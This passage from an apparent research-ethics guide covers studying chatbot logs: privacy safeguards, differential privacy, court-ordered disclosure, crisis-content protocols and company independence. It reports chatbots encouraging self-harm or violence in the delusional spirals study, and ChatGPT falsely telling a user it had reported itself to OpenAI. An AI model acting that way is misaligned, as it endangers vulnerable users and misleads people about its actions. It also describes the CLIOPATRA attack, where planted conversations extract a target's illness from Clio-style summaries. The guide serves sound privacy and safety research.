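| "I'm the only midwife on the island." | Nothing | The job, once a reader knows the island |
| "My brother's trial was on the news last night." | Nothing | The news report and the date of the message |

Even a good filter misses some identifying details in a long chat history. If a donor's surname appears 100 times and the software catches 95% of the mentions, five remain, and a reader needs only one to identify the donor. Someone on the team must therefore check a sample of each file by hand before other researchers read it.

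Only a short list of named, trained people should read the messages, and the person who keeps the donor list should not be one of them. A research assistant who recognizes a donor should stop reading and hand the file to a colleague. Recognizing a donor is more likely if the team recruits near its own university.

*Secure machines* matter because a single mistake can expose the whole dataset. Tran and colleagues cite WotNot, a chatbot provider that exposed more than 340,000 private chat logs through an unprotected cloud system in 2024. Amani and colleagues kept their donated histories on the institution's secure servers and gave access only to authorized team members. The hypothetical team should also encrypt the files and block downloads to laptops.

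The last step is to *set a deletion date*. Amani and colleagues promise to delete the donated data within three years of the study's completion. A calendar date would be clearer to donors, because researchers can keep extending a study. The date should also cover backups, spreadsheets with copied passages, and any text that an outside company still holds.

### Outside AI models are another reader

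When researchers send a donor's message to a commercial AI model for classification, they disclose it to the company that runs the model, even if nobody there reads it. Amani and colleagues sent donated conversations to models run by OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, though they state that they did not share the donated datasets with any third party. For this work, they sent each company only conversations from its own chatbot, so it had received the text before. But a donor may have deleted the original since exporting it, and the researchers' request could create a new copy under a different account.

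The table compares how recent studies limited what the companies could do with the text.

| Study and material | Where the text went | Use for training | Retention by the AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amani and colleagues, ChatGPT histories | OpenAI, through a workspace for educational institutions | Prohibited | The ethics statement gives no period |
| Amani and colleagues, other histories | The company behind each chatbot | The ethics statement does not mention it | The ethics statement gives no period |
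| Monteiro and colleagues, short extracts from ChatGPT histories | OpenAI, through its interface for developers | Switched off | Left to OpenAI's terms, which could include storage to monitor abuse |

Monteiro and colleagues explained this limit most clearly, telling participants before asking for consent that OpenAI would process the text. A company can keep a message without training on it, and a stored message can leak or end up in court, but many researchers concentrate on the ban on training.

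In May 2025, the court hearing The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, and OpenAI had to keep storing new ones until late September. OpenAI said the order covered ordinary use of its developer interface, but not its university workspaces or customers with a zero-retention agreement. Researchers who had told donors that OpenAI would delete their messages after 30 days could have broken that promise through no fault of their own.

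The hypothetical team should either run an open model itself or ask the model's provider for a zero-retention agreement before sending it any data. Open models can handle large studies. Zaman and Garimella used Llama 3.3, which anyone can download, to check more than a million messages for personal information.

### What totals can reveal

Publishing only totals removes most of the risk, but some totals describe very few people. A common safeguard is to set a minimum group size. For Anthropic's tool, Tamkin and colleagues set minimums for both conversations and accounts, because one person could otherwise fill a group with dozens of conversations.

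Readers can sometimes work out a number the tool has withheld. Anthropic gives the example of a category of 100 conversations, which the tool sorts by how frustrated the user was.

| Frustration | Published share | Number of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 70 |
| Medium | 29% | 29 |
| High | Withheld | 100 − 70 − 29 = 1 |

Anthropic does not count this as a privacy harm unless it exposes an identifiable person, small group or organization. That standard is reasonable when the data describes frustration among anonymous users. But suppose the category were students at one small college and the withheld answer were "describes a plan for suicide". The college would learn that one conversation described such a plan, and might try to find the student who wrote it. The researchers could prevent this by combining the two smaller groups and publishing 30% for "medium or high".

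Minimum group sizes also fail to protect people when everyone in a group has the same secret. If 60 members of a recognizable congregation all asked about bankruptcy, a minimum of 50 would not protect any of them.

### The Imperial College audit

Before publishing the results of its 2026 pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the results. It gave the lab a *threat model*, a document that sets out who might attack the data, what they could know and what would count as a successful attack.

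The imagined attacker is based on the UK data-protection regulator's "motivated intruder", a competent person who will use any public source to identify someone. This attacker knows how the tool works and has all the published results, but cannot see conversations. The attack succeeds if it links a person to their use of Claude, reveals a sensitive fact about them, or exposes a small group or an organization's private plans. It can succeed without singling out one person, because a short list of real people may be harmful enough.

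The auditors had two weeks and $1,000 in credits for using Claude, with an offer of more. They did not identify anyone, but they linked one category, with high confidence, to a popular open-source software project because the category's description kept distinctive wording from the project. Anthropic did not consider this a violation, since the link exposed no identifiable user, but it plans to make descriptions less likely to repeat such wording. It will also run the auditors' linking method on future releases.

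This is good evidence that an outsider would struggle to identify someone from that release. It is weaker evidence about the tool, because Anthropic's staff had already removed or edited some of the descriptions, and the company wrote the threat model.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue that the audit assumed too weak an attacker. They built a local copy of the tool and gave it invented medical conversations mixed with real conversations from WildChat. Their attacker could add conversations to the data, knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the target's illness from the category descriptions. When the copy ran on Claude models, the attacker got a confident answer for 17 of 100 targets and was right about all 17. With 100,000 conversations in the data, the share fell to 2%, even though the attacker knew five symptoms. Minimum group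 sizes did not stop the attack, and AI checks for private details missed major leaks.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. The company does not reveal the period a study covers until the study is over, and the planted conversations would have to be randomly sampled and pass human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. But the target's own conversation must also be in the sample, which the attacker can't arrange. The attack therefore poses little risk to an ordinary Claude user as long as it remains impractical, though nobody has proved that it will.

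### What differential privacy promises and costs

Differential privacy, which Facebook used for its dataset of web links, offers a mathematical guarantee. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, apply it to descriptions of chatbot conversations. The guarantee compares two datasets, x and x′, that are identical except that one of them contains an extra conversation. M is the method that produces the published results, and E is any set of possible results:

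Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The results must be almost equally likely with or without the extra conversation. The number ε (epsilon) sets how much the probabilities may differ, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions, often zero. If ε is 0.04 and δ is zero, a result that had a 10% chance without Dana's conversation can have at most a 10.4% chance with it. A reader of the results therefore learns almost nothing about whether her conversation was in the data, whatever else they know about her.

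With the usual kind of random noise, the average error in a single count is about 1/ε.

| ε | Largest factor by which a probability can change (e^ε) | Average error in one count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.04 | 25 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 5 | 148 | 0.2 |

If the chatbot gave 30 dangerous answers, the hypothetical team would see a number close to 30 at an ε of 1, but might see 5 or 55 at an ε of 0.04. Each further question about the same conversations uses up some of the total ε. A study that divided a total of 1 equally among 20 questions would have only 0.05 for each, with an average error of 20.

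Liu and colleagues measured how many topics found in LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations without formal privacy protection were still found once it was added. With their loosest setting, 72% survived. Fewer than 8% survived with the strictest, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strictest setting is not very strict, because the values of ε for its separate steps add up to 5, which allows the probability of a given output to change by a factor of up to 148. This is a worst-case limit, and the real leakage may be much smaller.

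A Google study shows that the method can work with more data and broader questions. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, analyzed 2.1 million Gemini conversations about creating or editing images, with a total ε of at most 0.04. They also dropped groups with fewer than 50 conversations. Without looking at any images or prompts, they could still describe about 800 groups and estimate, for example, that nearly 80% of conversations about social and viral images involved people. But the noise prevented precise comparisons of prompt wording.

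In both studies, the guarantee covers only one conversation, but many people have hundreds. For someone with 100 conversations in the data, an ε of 0.04 per conversation adds up to 4 for the person, and the maximum factor rises from 1.04 to about 55. Liu and colleagues describe protecting all of a user's conversations together as an open problem. They also point out that differential privacy protects only what researchers publish, so it would not help if someone stole the original logs.

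Differential privacy suits a company that wants to publish broad patterns of use. It works poorly for the invented team's main question, because dangerous answers to distressed people are rare and the noise it adds hides rare events first. For the detailed part of its study, the team should rely on secure machines and a small group of readers, and publish only totals that cover many people.

### Quoting, paraphrasing and sharing

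One real exchange may convince a reader more than a table would, but quoting it can expose the user. If the conversation comes from WildChat, anyone can search the dataset for an exact phrase, open the whole conversation and look for others from the same scrambled IP address. A donated conversation is harder to search for, unless the user posted the same words elsewhere, but a former partner might still recognize the story.

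Paraphrasing makes a conversation harder to find, but it changes the evidence. If the team claims that a reply was dangerous, readers need to see what the chatbot wrote. The team could quote the chatbot and paraphrase the user, after checking that the reply doesn't repeat the user's details. The team should then search the web for distinctive phrases from the passage and ask the donor to approve the final version.

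Researchers can let others check their work without publishing the conversations. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), a study of three public collections, includes only two de-identified excerpts. The data released with it include the labels given to conversations and the numbers behind the figures, but not the messages. Amani and colleagues published their code with invented data in the same format. Other researchers can use these materials to find errors in the calculations, but not to judge whether a label fits the conversation.

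They need the text for that, and a controlled release can provide it. DelusionEval tests how chatbots respond to delusions and related problems, using 725 short extracts called conversation windows. The extracts were selected from anonymized transcripts, then reviewed and anonymized again by hand. Releasing extracts instead of full histories gives readers fewer details to combine.

People who want the extracts must accept Stanford University's *DelusionEval Controlled Data Use Agreement* (2026). It allows only noncommercial research by approved staff trained in protecting human subjects. They may not try to identify or contact anyone, link the data to other sources in a way that could help identify someone, or pass the data on. The agreement also bans uses such as insurance, job screening and police profiling. Users must promptly report leaks, and they may not publish excerpts that materially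 increase the risk of identification. If the agreement ends, they must destroy their copies unless a law or formal institutional policy requires otherwise.

The agreement is a good model, with two gaps that the hypothetical team should fix in its own version. It stays in force until one side ends it, so a researcher who has finished a project has no deadline for deleting the data. It also leaves unclear whether sending an extract to a commercial chatbot counts as passing it to a third party, even though the dataset's purpose is to test chatbots. No agreement can stop a careless user from leaking the data. This one mainly lets Stanford University cut off access and hold the user responsible afterwards.

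### When a court demands the logs

A court can order a company to hand over conversations that its users thought were private. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted chat logs to see how ChatGPT used its journalism. The newspaper and other publishers asked for 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, but later proposed to hand over only those that matched certain search terms.

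On 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations after removing identifying details. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He noted that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, and found that the reduced sample, the de-identification and the court's limits on who could see the logs protected privacy well enough. The order does not make the conversations public. But the AOL file also held about 20 million items without names, and most were only a few words long.

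Researchers can receive such demands too. Boston College had recorded interviews with former members of Northern Irish paramilitary groups, who expected the recordings to stay confidential until the interviewees died. In 2011 the US government demanded some of the interviews on behalf of British authorities investigating a murder. The courts rejected the researchers' objections, and the college had to hand over part of the material.

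In the United States, a *Certificate of Confidentiality* protects participants much more strongly than a researcher's promise, because it bars researchers from giving identifiable, sensitive information to a court without the participant's consent. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issues certificates automatically for research it funds that collects such information. Other researchers can apply if their subject is related to health, as a study of distressed users would be. The certificate also covers data without names if there is even a very small risk that someone could identify a person, which makes it well suited to long chat logs. It does not override mandatory reporting laws, such as those on child abuse.

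The certificate would protect the hypothetical team's copy of a donor's log, but not the original in the donor's ChatGPT account or OpenAI's own records. A lawyer in a divorce case could still demand the conversations from the donor. The team should apply for the certificate before recruiting anyone and explain this limit in the consent form. It should also ask the university's lawyers whether the certificate would cover messages held by an outside AI company, and keep the messages on its own computers if the lawyers are unsure.

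## Handling suicidal, violent and abusive content found in the logs

The donors' consent form describes what the team will do if it finds a message about suicide, so the team needs a plan before it opens the first file. The plan must also cover threats against other people, child abuse, and illegal images. The delusional spirals study is the closest precedent.

### The delusional spirals study

Between September 2025 and January 2026, Moore and colleagues ran an online survey for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them. They advertised it on a private social media site, in public announcements and by word of mouth. Respondents could describe what had happened and upload their logs, and every question was optional. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, a nonprofit community for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. With each person's consent, the nonprofit removed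 identifiers from these logs before the researchers saw them.

The researchers excluded logs that were not in English, were hard to convert to text or showed no sign of delusions. They kept logs from 19 people, containing 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Almost a third of the messages came from one person's log. Another participant came to believe that the chatbot was conscious, that OpenAI was committing genocide, and that its employees therefore had to die. This participant died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot. Anyone reading that log a few weeks earlier would have had to consider the risk to both the user and other people.

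There were too many messages to label by hand, so the researchers defined 28 behaviors, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash score how well each message matched each definition, from 0 to 10. For the behaviors involving self-harm and violence, they set a cutoff of nine to reduce false alarms. Three people checked each label in a sample of 560, and the model's labels matched the majority view 77.9% of the time. Two researchers also read every message the model flagged as suicidal or violent.

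| What the model flagged | Messages flagged | Confirmed by the two readers | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| User expresses suicidal thoughts | 81 | 69 | 85% |
| User expresses violent thoughts | 133 | 82 | 62% |

Reading the flagged messages removes false alarms but doesn't find the cases the model missed. In a random sample covering all 28 behaviors, the model missed 6 of the 25 matches that most human raters had marked. The confirmed counts are therefore probably too low, especially because people often use euphemisms for suicide.

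The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4% of the suicidal messages, and encouraged or enabled self-harm after 9.9%. They encouraged the user after 33.3% of the violent messages and discouraged violence after only 16.7%, according to the summary by Moore and colleagues. One sentence in the paper gives 17% for encouragement, apparently a mix-up of the two figures. These percentages come from the logs of only 19 volunteers, so they are weak evidence of how chatbots usually respond.

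In their ethics statement, Moore and colleagues report that an IRB approved the study and that all the researchers had training in human-subjects research. They de-identified the logs before analysis and will not release them in full. They do not explain what someone reading the logs was supposed to do about a recent suicidal message or a threat against a real person, whether the team ever had to act on one, or what support the people reading the logs had. The IRB application may have covered all this, and the team included a psychiatrist, but other researchers can't adopt procedures that haven't been published.

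The researchers could reach some of the participants, because they interviewed many of them for a companion study. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews with nine people, some of whom had lost sleep, money or relationships.

### How many crisis messages to expect

The best-known estimate comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which reported that in a given week about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warned that these figures could change a lot as its methods improved. Its February 2026 update on mental health gave no new rate. If 0.15% still applied to the 900 million weekly users in that update, about 1.35 million people a week would be having conversations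 with signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

A weekly rate understates what the hypothetical team will find, because a donated history can cover two years. Suppose 1,000 donors each supply 100 weeks of conversations and use ChatGPT every week. The number of histories containing such a conversation would be only one or two if the same people are in crisis every week, and 150 if nobody is in crisis for more than one week. The true number is probably in between, and higher if the team advertises for people who have felt distressed.

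### Why most alarms are false

Suicidal planning, like dangerous answers, is rare enough for false alarms to outnumber correct ones. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. For example, a classifier might catch 90% of people who show signs of suicidal planning (its sensitivity) and correctly clear 99% of the others (its specificity). A team might run it on a week of conversations from 100,000 ordinary users, 150 of whom (0.15%) show such signs.

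| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows signs of suicidal planning or intent | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| Does not | 999 | 98,851 | 99,850 |
| Total | 1,134 | 98,866 | 100,000 |

Only 135 of the 1,134 flags, or about 12%, are correct. If the team phoned everyone the classifier flagged, it would make about seven mistaken calls for each correct one and still miss 15 people in danger. Reading the flagged conversations first would reduce the mistaken calls. At five minutes each, this would take about 95 hours. If readers keep 90% of the true cases and dismiss 95% of the false ones, about 71% of the remaining flags will be correct, but the readers will have dismissed another 13 or 14 people in danger.

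The same classifier works much better in a group where suicidal planning is more common. If 100 of 1,000 donors show signs of it, the classifier flags 90 of them and nine other donors, so 91% of its flags are correct. This helps explain why Moore and colleagues could confirm most of their suicidal flags, although they counted messages, not people. Their tool's success rate would be much lower among a company's ordinary users. They recommend using the tool only for broad statistics or to choose messages for people to check.

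### Who could find the person

The team can act on a message only if somebody can connect it to a person.

| Source | Who can make the connection | What the team can do |
|---|---|---|
| Donated histories | The team, through its list of donors | Contact the donor as the consent form describes |
| Paid panel | The panel firm | Give the firm a case number, if the contract provides for it |
| Anonymous public dataset | Usually nobody | Study the pattern and leave the writer alone |
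| Company logs read on the company's computers | The company | Alert its safety staff through a channel agreed beforehand |
| Aggregate access | Only the company | Report a worrying category, since the team never sees a message |

A WildChat message may be three years old, and its writer had no account. Researchers would have to piece together clues to identify the writer. Privacy safeguards exist to prevent this, and licenses such as DelusionEval's forbid it.

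With aggregate access, the team might receive a category such as "user describes plans for suicide" containing 80 conversations. The company could look for the accounts, but by then the conversations may be months old. If the company already checks such conversations as they happen, a second search adds little. The team should ask whether the company does this before the study starts, because it could otherwise wrongly assume that it does.

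### What the law requires

The duty to warn the intended victim of a threat comes from a California case about therapists, though researchers sometimes assume it applies to anyone who reads a threat. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's health service that he was going to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and about two months later he killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect someone whom their patient seriously threatens, which can mean warning the victim or calling the police.

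The duty depends on the relationship between therapist and patient, which a researcher reading a stranger's log does not have. It also concerns violence against other people. Two years later, in *Bellah v. Greenspoon*, a California appeals court refused to extend it to warning the parents of a suicidal patient. Some other states require therapists to act, some only permit them to break confidentiality, and the Texas Supreme Court declined to adopt the duty.

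A research team could still acquire a duty in other ways. In *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute* (2001), a case about children in homes with lead paint, Maryland's highest court held that a study can create a special relationship between researchers and participants. A team that promises to check every upload within a day may be liable if it leaves one unread for a month. Psychologists and doctors on the team should ask whether their professional rules apply while they are doing research. The invented team should therefore get legal advice for its own state and shouldn't promise donors a therapist's protection.

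The duty to report child abuse is much firmer. Every US state requires certain professionals, such as teachers, doctors and social workers, to report suspected abuse, and more than a dozen states require it of every adult. Reasonable suspicion is usually enough, so a researcher does not need proof and should not investigate. Many states do not require a report when a 40-year-old donor describes being abused at age ten, but a report may be required if the abuser still has access to children. Many states also require some professionals to report the abuse of elderly or dependent adults.

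*Images of child sexual abuse* are a separate problem because possessing them is itself a crime. US federal law has no general exception for researchers. It offers a narrow defense to someone who has fewer than three such images, promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, and shows them to nobody else. A research assistant who forwards an image to a supervisor to ask what to do may lose this defense.

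The safest course is to leave images out of the donation. If the team needs them, software should screen them first. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes using a classifier from the nonprofit Thorn and blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory used similar methods in 2023 to find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset for training image generators, and had a Canadian child-protection group confirm the matches. If such an image gets through the screening, the reader should close the file, make no copy, and call the university's lawyers, who can arrange a report to the police or the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

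### What a review board will ask for

Suicide researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. The US National Institute of Mental Health publishes advice for studies of people at high risk of suicide. In 2021 the psychologist Matthew Nock and other experts, including people who had been suicidal, published a consensus statement on studies that monitor participants through phones and wearable devices. It covers what to tell participants, how often to check the data, and how to respond to different levels of risk.

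An IRB will probably want the same from the hypothetical team. It will ask who will read the messages and how soon, which clinician will be on call, and how the clinician will assess the danger. Many studies use the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a set of questions about wishing to be dead, specific plans and past attempts. The board may also ask how the team will handle weekends and donors abroad. Nigeria's criminal code has long treated attempted suicide as an offense, so a team with donors there must check the current law before it promises to call the police.

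Survey answers need as much attention as the logs. Donors in the study by Chu and colleagues had completed the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire whose last item covers thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself. Someone who ticks "nearly every day" is reporting a current danger, while a message in the log may be a year old. The team must either read those answers the same day or use the PHQ-8, which omits that item.

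### A decision path

A donor who uploads a file was alive after writing every message in it, so the team can only act on danger from the upload onward. The most useful step is therefore to ask donors how they are when they upload, and to show everyone a helpline whatever they answer. The team should also run its classifier on the file that day, because if it waits until coding starts, it may not read a message from May until September.

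When readers find something alarming, they should not decide alone. They should take it to the clinician on call, who works through these questions in order:

| Question | If yes | If no or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Is it clearly fiction, role-play or someone else's words? | Record the decision and carry on | Treat it as real for now |
| Does it suggest that a child is being abused? | Report it as state law requires, however old the message is | Next question |
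| Does it threaten a particular person or place? | Call the lawyers the same day, and the police if the threat is credible and imminent | Next question |
| Is it recent, for example from the 30 days before upload? | Next question | Read the latest messages and the donor's survey answers; if they show no current danger, record the decision |
| Can the team reach the person? | Next question | Alert the company or panel firm if it has agreed to act |
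| Did the person agree to contact? | The clinician calls the same day | Act only on the exception stated in the consent form |

The answer to more than one of these questions can be yes. For example, a threat to kill someone and then oneself needs both a call to the police and a plan for the donor. Researchers should expect to spend time on the first question, because Moore and colleagues revised their instructions many times to help the model separate role-play from sincere statements.

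Suppose a donor uploads their chat history on 30 May and a reader opens it on 2 June. In a message from 24 May, the donor wrote that they could not go on and had chosen a date. Their later messages are about a tax return, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that they are safe. The clinician should call the donor on 2 June, explain how the team came to read the message, and ask directly about suicidal thoughts. Moore and colleagues cite clinical research suggesting that talking about such thoughts can help. If the donor is in danger, the clinician can help make a safety plan or stay on the line until someone arrives. If the donor does not answer, the team should do what it promised in the form, which might mean calling a person the donor has named.

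The research team can let people who donate their chat logs name a trusted contact, as ChatGPT does for its users. In the system OpenAI describes in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, a user can name one adult, who must accept the role within a week. If software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and encourages the user to reach out to that person directly. Trained people then review the case before OpenAI sends a notification. In a study, donors would likewise choose the contact while well and learn about an alert before it goes out.

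Contacting a donor can also cause harm if a violent partner reads the donor's messages. The team should ask each donor for a safe way and time to call, and the clinician should not mention suicide, abuse or even the study to anyone else who picks up. Donors who refuse all contact can still take part if the consent form states one exception, such as an imminent danger to life. Requiring everyone to accept a call would be simpler but would drive away people who fear the police or a forced hospital stay, and their conversations may differ from other donors'.

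### People who never agreed to contact

The hardest case is a person in the company's logs who has never heard of the study. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. A researcher who read those messages in time would have been the only person who knew. A mistaken phone call seems a small harm compared with missing a case like hers, and a team that read such a message and did nothing would find it hard to explain that to her parents.

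Some evidence suggests that contact can help even people who have refused help. In a trial that the psychiatrist Jerome Motto began in San Francisco in 1969, hospital staff sent short, friendly letters to a random half of 843 patients who had refused further care. In the first two years, fewer patients died by suicide in the group that received letters than in the group that didn't. Later trials of similar contact have had mixed results. Motto's patients also knew the hospital, while a chatbot user would hear from a stranger who had read their private conversations.

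One argument against contacting users is that, with the imagined classifier, 88% of the people called would not have shown signs of suicidal planning. Some of them would be frightened to learn that a university had read their chats. A police visit can end in a forced hospital stay or violence. The team would also have to identify people it had promised to keep anonymous. If the news spread, people might stop telling chatbots how they feel, which would remove an outlet for some who have told nobody else.

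Samaritans, a British suicide-prevention charity, met strong objections when it launched *Samaritans Radar*, a free app for Twitter users, in October 2014. The app scanned the tweets of everyone a subscriber followed and emailed the subscriber when it found a phrase such as "tired of being alone". The people who wrote the tweets had not agreed to this and received no notice. Samaritans pointed out that the tweets were public and that friends might otherwise miss a call for help.

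Critics, including people with mental health problems, replied that a bully or a former partner could subscribe too and learn when someone was most vulnerable. Some said they would stop tweeting about how they felt. Samaritans suspended the app after nine days and later closed it for good. Samaritans meant well, and the app used only public posts. Chatbot conversations are private, so researchers have less justification for passing on an alert, although a trained clinician is a safer recipient than any Twitter user who signs up.

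Resolving the dispute depends mainly on how often an alarm is right and whether contacting the user helps. In a million strangers' logs, alarms are seldom right, and nobody knows whether contact helps. The hypothetical team should not try to identify people in those logs. It should arrange with the company for a reader who finds a recent, specific danger to send the conversation's code to the company's safety staff, who may already know about the case and can reply inside the chat. This leaves the decision to the company, which may respond poorly but can at least see what the user wrote next.

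### Crisis messages as research data

People who ask for help in a crisis may object to any later use of their words, even one that identifies nobody. In January 2022 Politico reported that Crisis Text Line, a US nonprofit whose volunteers counsel people by text message, was sharing conversation data with Loris, a company it had founded, to help build the customer-service software Loris sold. Crisis Text Line said that it had removed identifying details and that texters had accepted its terms of service. It ended the arrangement within days and asked Loris to delete the data.

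Texters had a link to those terms when they first wrote in, but few suicidal people will study a contract before asking for help. Many of the critics also objected that messages from people trying to stay alive had been used to help a business deal with customers. For the same reason, if the invented team trains a distress classifier on donated messages, it should not sell the classifier or give it to a chatbot company unless donors have separately agreed.

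### Telling the company about dangerous replies

The team will sometimes find a reply too dangerous to leave unreported for the year before publication. The team should promptly report the behavior to the company without revealing the donor. The report can describe the pattern, name the model and date, and include an invented conversation that produces the same kind of reply. If only the real exchange shows the problem, the team needs the donor's permission to share it. Donors should also know that lawyers might ask for the report, since a California court has grouped several mental health cases against OpenAI into one proceeding.

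The team must check the evidence by hand before sending it. The software used by Chu and colleagues found only about a third of the replies that human readers classified as setting a boundary, pushing back or referring the user elsewhere. A team that relied on this software's count could accuse a company of failing to refer people to help when its chatbot had often done so. OpenAI also uses "safety summaries" to carry signs of risk from earlier conversations into later ones, so a reply may depend on something the researcher cannot see in the chat.

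Someone reading the logs should not assume that the company already knows about such content. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, studied a conversation in which ChatGPT insisted that it had reported itself to the company, which it had no ability to do. He told Fortune (2025) that it was so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether the chatbot had gained this ability.

### What companies do with flagged chats

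Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators once searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes broader procedures, in which software flags conversations and trained staff read them in context. Staff can ban the user, and if they see an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police. For users who may harm themselves, the document describes crisis resources, alerts to the parents of teenagers and the plan for trusted contacts, but does not mention calling the police.

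The company aims to review trusted-contact cases within an hour, according to mHealthSpot's *ChatGPT introduces Trusted Contact feature to alert loved ones about self-harm discussions*. That is far faster than any university team could manage. But the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported in October 2026 that similar alerts for parents did not arrive when its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent.

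OpenAI answered that alerts can take several hours to activate after accounts are linked, so most of the tests may have ended too early. The testers replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that they did receive alerts for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Both sides could be partly right, and only the company's records would settle it. In the meantime, the hypothetical team should not treat the company's monitoring as a substitute for its own plan.

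### Looking after the readers

Reading these messages can harm the reader. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by content moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. Those moderators often saw violent images, and much less is known about how reading long private conversations affects people. But someone who reads a user's logs can get to know that user over months, sometimes up to the day the user died. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material, and a worker who felt she was reading people's diaries for a living.

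The team should tell applicants what the job involves before hiring them, and let anyone refuse a file without giving a reason. A student whose supervisor also grades them may not feel free to refuse, so someone else should assign the files. Nobody should read crisis conversations alone or late at night. Two hours of this reading a day is a reasonable starting limit, though no study has established the right number. Software can label files by type of content in advance, so that a reader who has recently lost someone to suicide can leave files that mention it to a colleague.

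Readers who raise an alarm also need to know what happened afterward. A clinician can tell them that someone reached the donor, and reveal nothing more. When the writer can't be traced, as with an anonymous dataset, the reader may keep wondering whether that person survived. The team should budget for regular meetings with a counselor who does not report to the lead researcher, and should continue to offer these meetings for several months after the reading ends.

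## Keeping the research independent of the company

A researcher can have a university post, ethics approval and lawful access to the data, and still depend on the company in ways that affect the findings. Almost every study in this field calls itself independent, so six narrower questions are more useful than the word:

1. Who chose the question, and could the company refuse it?
2. Who can see the raw data, as opposed to totals?
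3. Who can delay or stop publication, and on what grounds?
4. Who pays, whether in money, computing or staff time?
5. Who can repeat the analysis?
6. Who can end access?

A study can do well on some of these tests and badly on others. Meta's studies of the 2020 US election are the best-documented example, because the project had its own observer.

### The Meta election studies

In August 2020 Facebook, now Meta, announced that it would work with academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led a group of 17 outside researchers. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, agreed to watch the project and report on it. He sat in on 350 online meetings, read drafts and emails, and conducted 41 interviews. *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election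 Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023) is an interview with Wagner about what he saw.

Meta paid for the studies, and its staff handled the data on individual users. The academics took no money from the company. They could check the code and watch Meta's researchers run an analysis on a shared screen, but they could not load the raw data onto their own computers.

In return, the academics controlled the design, the interpretation of the results and the framing of the papers. An outside academic was always the lead author, and the academics had the final say over the conclusions, according to *Facebook’s Algorithm Is ‘Influential’ but Doesn’t Necessarily Change Beliefs, Researchers Say*. Meta could refuse anything that threatened users' privacy or broke a legal obligation. Its executives were not supposed to see the results until a few weeks before publication.

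The researchers also preregistered the studies, meaning they recorded their hypotheses and planned analyses before they had the results. This made it harder for either side to drop an awkward question or switch to a more convenient measure.

*Science* and *Nature* published the first four papers on 27 July 2023.

| Study | What people saw | Political attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, in place of the usual algorithm | More political and untrustworthy content; less uncivil content on Facebook | No detectable change in polarization |
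| Reshared posts removed | Less political news | No detectable change in polarization, but people knew less about the news |
| About a third fewer posts from like-minded sources | More varied sources | No detectable change |
| No experiment; an analysis of news seen by 208 million US users | Conservatives and liberals saw largely different political news | Not measured |

In the first study, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), people also spent much less time on both platforms without the algorithm. All three experiments ran for about three months around a presidential election, when most people have already made up their minds. Wagner says this is probably the least likely time to find a fall in polarization.

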